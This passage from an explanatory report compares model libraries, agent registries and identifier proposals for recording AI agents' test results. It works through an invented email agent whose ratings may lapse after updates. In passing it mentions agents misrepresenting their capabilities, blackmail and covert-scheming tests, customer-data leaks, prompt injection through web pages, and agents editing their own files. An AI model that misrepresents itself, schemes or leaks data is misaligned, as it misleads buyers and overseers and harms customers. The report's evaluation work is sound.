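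## Registries and model libraries

A shop considering buying Fern, the invented email assistant, needs to find its test record and check that the record still applies after an update. A model library or an agent registry could hold that record. A model library lists trained models, usually with test scores and a model card, which describes the model's purpose, design and training data. An agent registry lists agents that people can use, and may give each one's maker, tools and permissions. At present, the many scores in model libraries are for models rather than agents, and most agent registries include no test results.

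### What model libraries record

In February 2026, the model library Hugging Face Hub introduced a system that stores scores on each model's page and ranks them on each benchmark's page (Hugging Face, *Community Evals*, 2026). According to Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, submitters must give only the benchmark, the task within it and the score. They can add a date, a link to the logs or a paper, and a free-text note on the setup, such as "no-tools". The system has no separate field for the scaffold, the system prompt or the token budget.

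Anyone can propose a score for any model on Hugging Face, and the score appears with a "community" badge while the proposal is open. The model's author can remove a disputed score by closing the proposal, whether the score is a mistake or an accurate result that makes the model look bad. A "verified" badge means that the test ran on Hugging Face's computing service with the Inspect framework. The badge is good evidence that the test took place, but it doesn't show that the model would score similarly with another scaffold.

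The rankings identify each entry by its model. The example code in Hugging Face's *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data* prints the rank, model name and score of the top entries on SWE-bench Verified, although scores on that benchmark also depend on the scaffold. The benchmark's settings file must name one evaluation framework, which helps a little, but a score taken from a paper may come from a different setup.

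*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a fuller format and a public collection of more than 200,000 results. Each record gives the model and its developer, who ran the test, how they accessed the model and what settings they used. For agents, it can also include the tools and the sandbox. LLaMA 65B, an older model, has scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge test because the testers used different evaluation software. The collection keeps both scores, so a reader can see the conflict and its cause. It also accepts records with missing details, since a stricter rule would exclude most older results.

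### What agent registries record

Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) wanted an inventory of which agents exist, who owns them and where they run. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a public inventory of this kind for well-known products. It covers 30 agents, with 45 fields for each. The researchers filled these in from public documents and correspondence with the makers, and ran no tests of their own.

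Each entry in the Index describes a product, which can cover many different agents. Nine of the 30 products let customers choose among models from several companies. For platforms where customers build their own agents, the entry describes the most capable version they could readily set up. The Index also records whether the maker has published test results, and usually the maker has not. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, and only four products had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The edition describes products as they were at the end of 2025, so some entries are probably out of date.

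The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced, is decentralised. Each agent's provider publishes an "agent card", a small file at a standard web address, which other agents read to decide whether to send that agent work. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must give a name, description, version, connection details, accepted formats and a list of skills. It must also have a "capabilities" field, which covers technical features such as streaming, not how well the agent performs.

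*We Have All the Cards* (2026) explains that the provider writes the skill descriptions in free text and that signing the card is optional. A signature can show who published the card and that nobody has altered it since, but a signed card can still contain exaggerated claims. The standard fields don't include the model or any test results. The software company Storyteq tells developers not to expect fields for tools, permissions or model selection either.

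ERC-8004 is a registry on public blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. Each agent gets a numbered token that points to a file describing it, and users can post ratings under that number. Xiong, Li and colleagues counted about 173,000 registrations on three blockchains by mid-May 2026 (*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, 2026). Only about 7% had a valid file and at least one working service. Ratings may measure uptime, success rate or something else, so two agents' averages may not measure the same thing. The design also includes independent checks of an agent's work, but these were not yet running on the three blockchains.

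### Proposals for identifiers and ratings

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose identifying a much narrower unit, the instance, which is roughly one user's chat session. The identifier would have one part for the system and another for the session, and could link to the system card, past incidents, and any instances that created the instance or that it created. Chan and colleagues compare the identifier to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to the history of one aircraft as well as information about its type.

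Identifying individual instances is useful for investigations because two sessions with the same product can behave differently, for example if an attacker hijacks one of them. Instances are too narrow for ratings, since nobody can run hundreds of tests on each session before it starts, so test results would have to be attached to the system half of the identifier. A follow-up, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), adds certificates that the issuer could revoke, covering things like an agent's tools or its handling of sensitive data.

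*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) describes the research prototype that comes closest to a registry of rated agents. Each entry is one version of an agent, with a manifest, a structured file that lists what the agent does, its permissions and the components it depends on. Each test result is a separate record tied to one version and a hash of its manifest. The record includes the method, settings and outputs so that others can rerun the test. A permanent log shows when a version becomes outdated or its publisher withdraws it. *AGENT-O* (2026) proposes cards for healthcare agents that separate the model's role, its specification and its deployment, and include evaluation.

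Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)* describes part of Loyal Agents, a project with Consumer Reports' Innovation Lab. The project aims to create a neutral service that rates how well agents perform and meet legal duties such as care and loyalty to the user. It plans to use language models as judges in simulated and real settings, and to secure the ratings cryptographically. The description doesn't specify whether a rating would end when an agent's model or tools change.

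| Catalogue | Status | What one entry covers | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face Hub | In use | A model | Yes, with the setup optional |
| Every Eval Ever | In use | One evaluation of a model | Yes, with settings where known |
| AI Agent Index | In use | A product | Only notes on what the maker has published |
| A2A agent card | In use | An agent at a web address | No standard field |
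| ERC-8004 | In use | A token pointing to an agent's file | User ratings |
| Identifiers from Chan and colleagues | Proposal | An instance | Through links |
| AgentHub | Prototype | One version of an agent | Yes, tied to that version |
| Loyal Agents | Stated aims | An agent | Planned |

### One entry through four changes

Suppose a registry lists three ratings for Fern 3.2. The first comes from Model M's page in a model library: the model refused 95% of harmful requests in its developer's standard scaffold. The other two come from tests of Fern itself, which handled 88% of the shop's emails correctly and leaked customer details in 3.2% of runs. Fern's maker or the shop then changes one thing at a time.

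| Change | Model M's refusal rate | Fern's success rate | Fern's leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Lapses for Fern | Lapses | Lapses |
| Scaffold update | Stands | Partial retest | Partial retest |
| Edited identity file | Stands | Stands if only the tone changes | Partial retest |
| Permission to use the web | Stands | Stands for old jobs after a short check | Lapses |

"Stands" in the Model M column means only that the score still holds for that model in the scaffold where its developer tested it.

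When Fern moves to a new model version, the old refusal rate stays on the old version's page, and Fern's entry should link to the new version's score. Fern's own ratings lapse because its instructions may not work equally well on the new model, as the blackmail tests on DeepSeek's models showed. The registry could still show the old leak rate as a provisional guess, since a forecast of no change for GPT-5.4 was on average as accurate as OpenAI's simulation.

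The entry also has to record the exact version, because suppliers may update a model without updating its documentation. Chan and colleagues report that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without revising the original system card. They propose giving a system a new identifier whenever its model changes, and linking a fine-tuned system to the original.

Most scaffold updates probably have little effect on task scores, judging by research on 35 releases of one scaffold, but a detail as small as a missing time limit can matter. A partial retest after each update is a reasonable compromise. The research didn't measure conduct, so it can't show whether leak rates also stay the same.

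To check the leak rate, the maker might repeat 200 of the original 1,800 runs in the same mix of settings. If the rate hasn't changed, the maker should expect six or seven leaks. If it treats 12 or more as a warning, and the runs are independent, it will get a false alarm about 3% of the time. It will detect a rise to 10% about 98% of the time, but a rise to 5% only about 30%. A change to memory, approval steps or the outgoing email filter would justify the full test.

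Making the greeting in Fern's identity file slightly warmer is unlikely to matter much, because Fern's leak rate varied little across the three identities tested. The testers did not try an edit that makes Fern bold and curious, and a persona high in openness made the Gemma model less safe. Such an edit might also delete a safety rule, as replacing OpenClaw's default SOUL.md would.

This evidence is indirect, because neither the persona study nor the Moltbook experiment compared a working agent's misconduct before and after an edit to its identity file. Until a study does, a partial retest of conduct after such an edit is a cautious choice, though a registry might reasonably waive the retest for edits that affect only tone.

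If Fern were given permission to use the web, it could type a customer's address into an online form. The original test gave it no web access, and the script that counted leaks checked only the emails Fern sent, so the 3.2% doesn't cover this route, whatever studies of other agents show. Outsiders could also plant instructions for Fern in web pages. In one of the scheming experiments, removing a single tool nearly eliminated covert misconduct, so adding one could plausibly increase it a lot.

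Fern's success rate at answering emails might still hold, because it still has the old tools. A short check would show whether the new tool makes it worse at this job. Fern has no rating yet for any new job, such as comparing competitors' prices.

A registry can apply these rules only if it detects the change. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes an identifier that includes a hash of the model's parameters and the software version. This identifier would change with a new model or scaffold, but it could stay the same after someone edited the identity file or granted web access. AgentHub's manifest includes permissions, so its hash would change with a new tool. Adding hashes of the instructions and identity file would reveal the remaining edits, including those an agent makes to its own files.

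### Three ways to organise the scores

The simplest design keeps scores only on the model's page, as the Hub does. A second gives every configuration its own rating and restarts that rating after each change. A third links the records, so Fern's entry points to Model M's results and adds Fern's own. This design also gives each result a status such as "current", "retest due" or "lapsed".

The second design costs the most. If Fern changes 12 times in a year, repeating the full test each time, at about $3,300 per test, would cost about $40,000. With linked records, the cost would be about $8,800 if two changes needed the full test, six needed 200 runs and four needed no testing. Keeping scores only on the model's page would cost Fern's maker nothing, but the shop would never learn about the 3.2%.

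Linking saves money only if someone decides honestly which changes are minor. Fern's maker has a reason to call every edit a change of tone, so the registry should set the rules in advance and have someone else check a sample of the decisions.

#### Changing the name

Renaming an agent to escape a bad record hardly affects the scores on a model's page, because those scores rate the model. Separate ratings for each entry are the most vulnerable to renaming, since a new entry starts with no history. A maker could also register 20 identical copies of an agent that leaks in 5% of runs, test each one 200 times and advertise the best result. There is a 72% chance that at least one copy would leak in 2.5% or less of its tests.

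Linked records can discourage this if each entry points to its predecessor and to an accountable company, and if the registry publishes every test. But someone can still hide the connection. Chan and colleagues note that a user could avoid a link between two instances by manually copying the inputs from one to the other.

Under ERC-8004, an identity is cheap and ratings need no proof. An owner can't rate its own agent directly, but can do so from other accounts. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of manipulation at 0.3 to 5.5 cents, depending on the blockchain. They flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers as probably coordinated fake accounts. On two of the three blockchains, removing those reviewers left more than three quarters of the rated agents with no valid reviews. An owner can also sell the identity token, so a buyer could acquire an agent's reputation and then change the file the token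 points to.

Asking agents about themselves does not replace testing them. Pautsch and colleagues tried to match each of 24 requests to the right agent out of eight. A search of the agents' descriptions put the right agent first 83% of the time. Adding interviews with the agents lowered this to 74% and raised the time from 0.6 to 101 seconds. The drop is only two or three requests, but Pautsch and colleagues also observed agents misrepresenting their capabilities.

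Voluntary certificates can also mislead. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites research by Edelman in which websites with one company's privacy certificate were less trustworthy than those without it. Makers of poor agents might likewise be the most eager to get certified, so a registry needs to check the certifiers too.

#### Protecting users

Scores on a model's page reveal almost nothing about who uses the model, but a public rating for every configuration could help competitors and attackers by showing which model, tools and permissions a particular shop uses. Identifiers for instances are even riskier, because outsiders could use them to track a person's activity across services, as they do with cookies.

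With linked records, the public entry can describe Fern 3.2 as a product while the shop keeps the results from its own inbox. The shop could show those results to an insurer or auditor without publishing them, but other shops would learn nothing from its experience unless it agreed to share a summary.

#### Borrowing a score from the model

Linked records can mislead buyers. A buyer who sees Model M's 95% refusal rate on Fern's page may assume that Fern also refuses 95% of harmful requests. This mistake is most likely when Fern has no results of its own, as is usual for products in the AI Agent Index. Keeping scores only on the model's page doesn't prevent it, because buyers can look up the model and draw the same conclusion.

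The registry could show "not tested" beside each property that nobody has measured in Fern, and avoid averaging the model's score with the agent's. It could also show how much the model's results varied between agents, so that buyers could judge how far to rely on those results for a new agent.

Makers could start linking records without a new registry. An A2A card already has a version number and an optional documentation address, where Fern's maker could publish its test record. A score on the Hub can also link to its logs, and EvalEval describes how scores on a model's page can link back to a full record. The signature on an A2A card wouldn't cover the contents of the linked page, so the test record would need its own signature.
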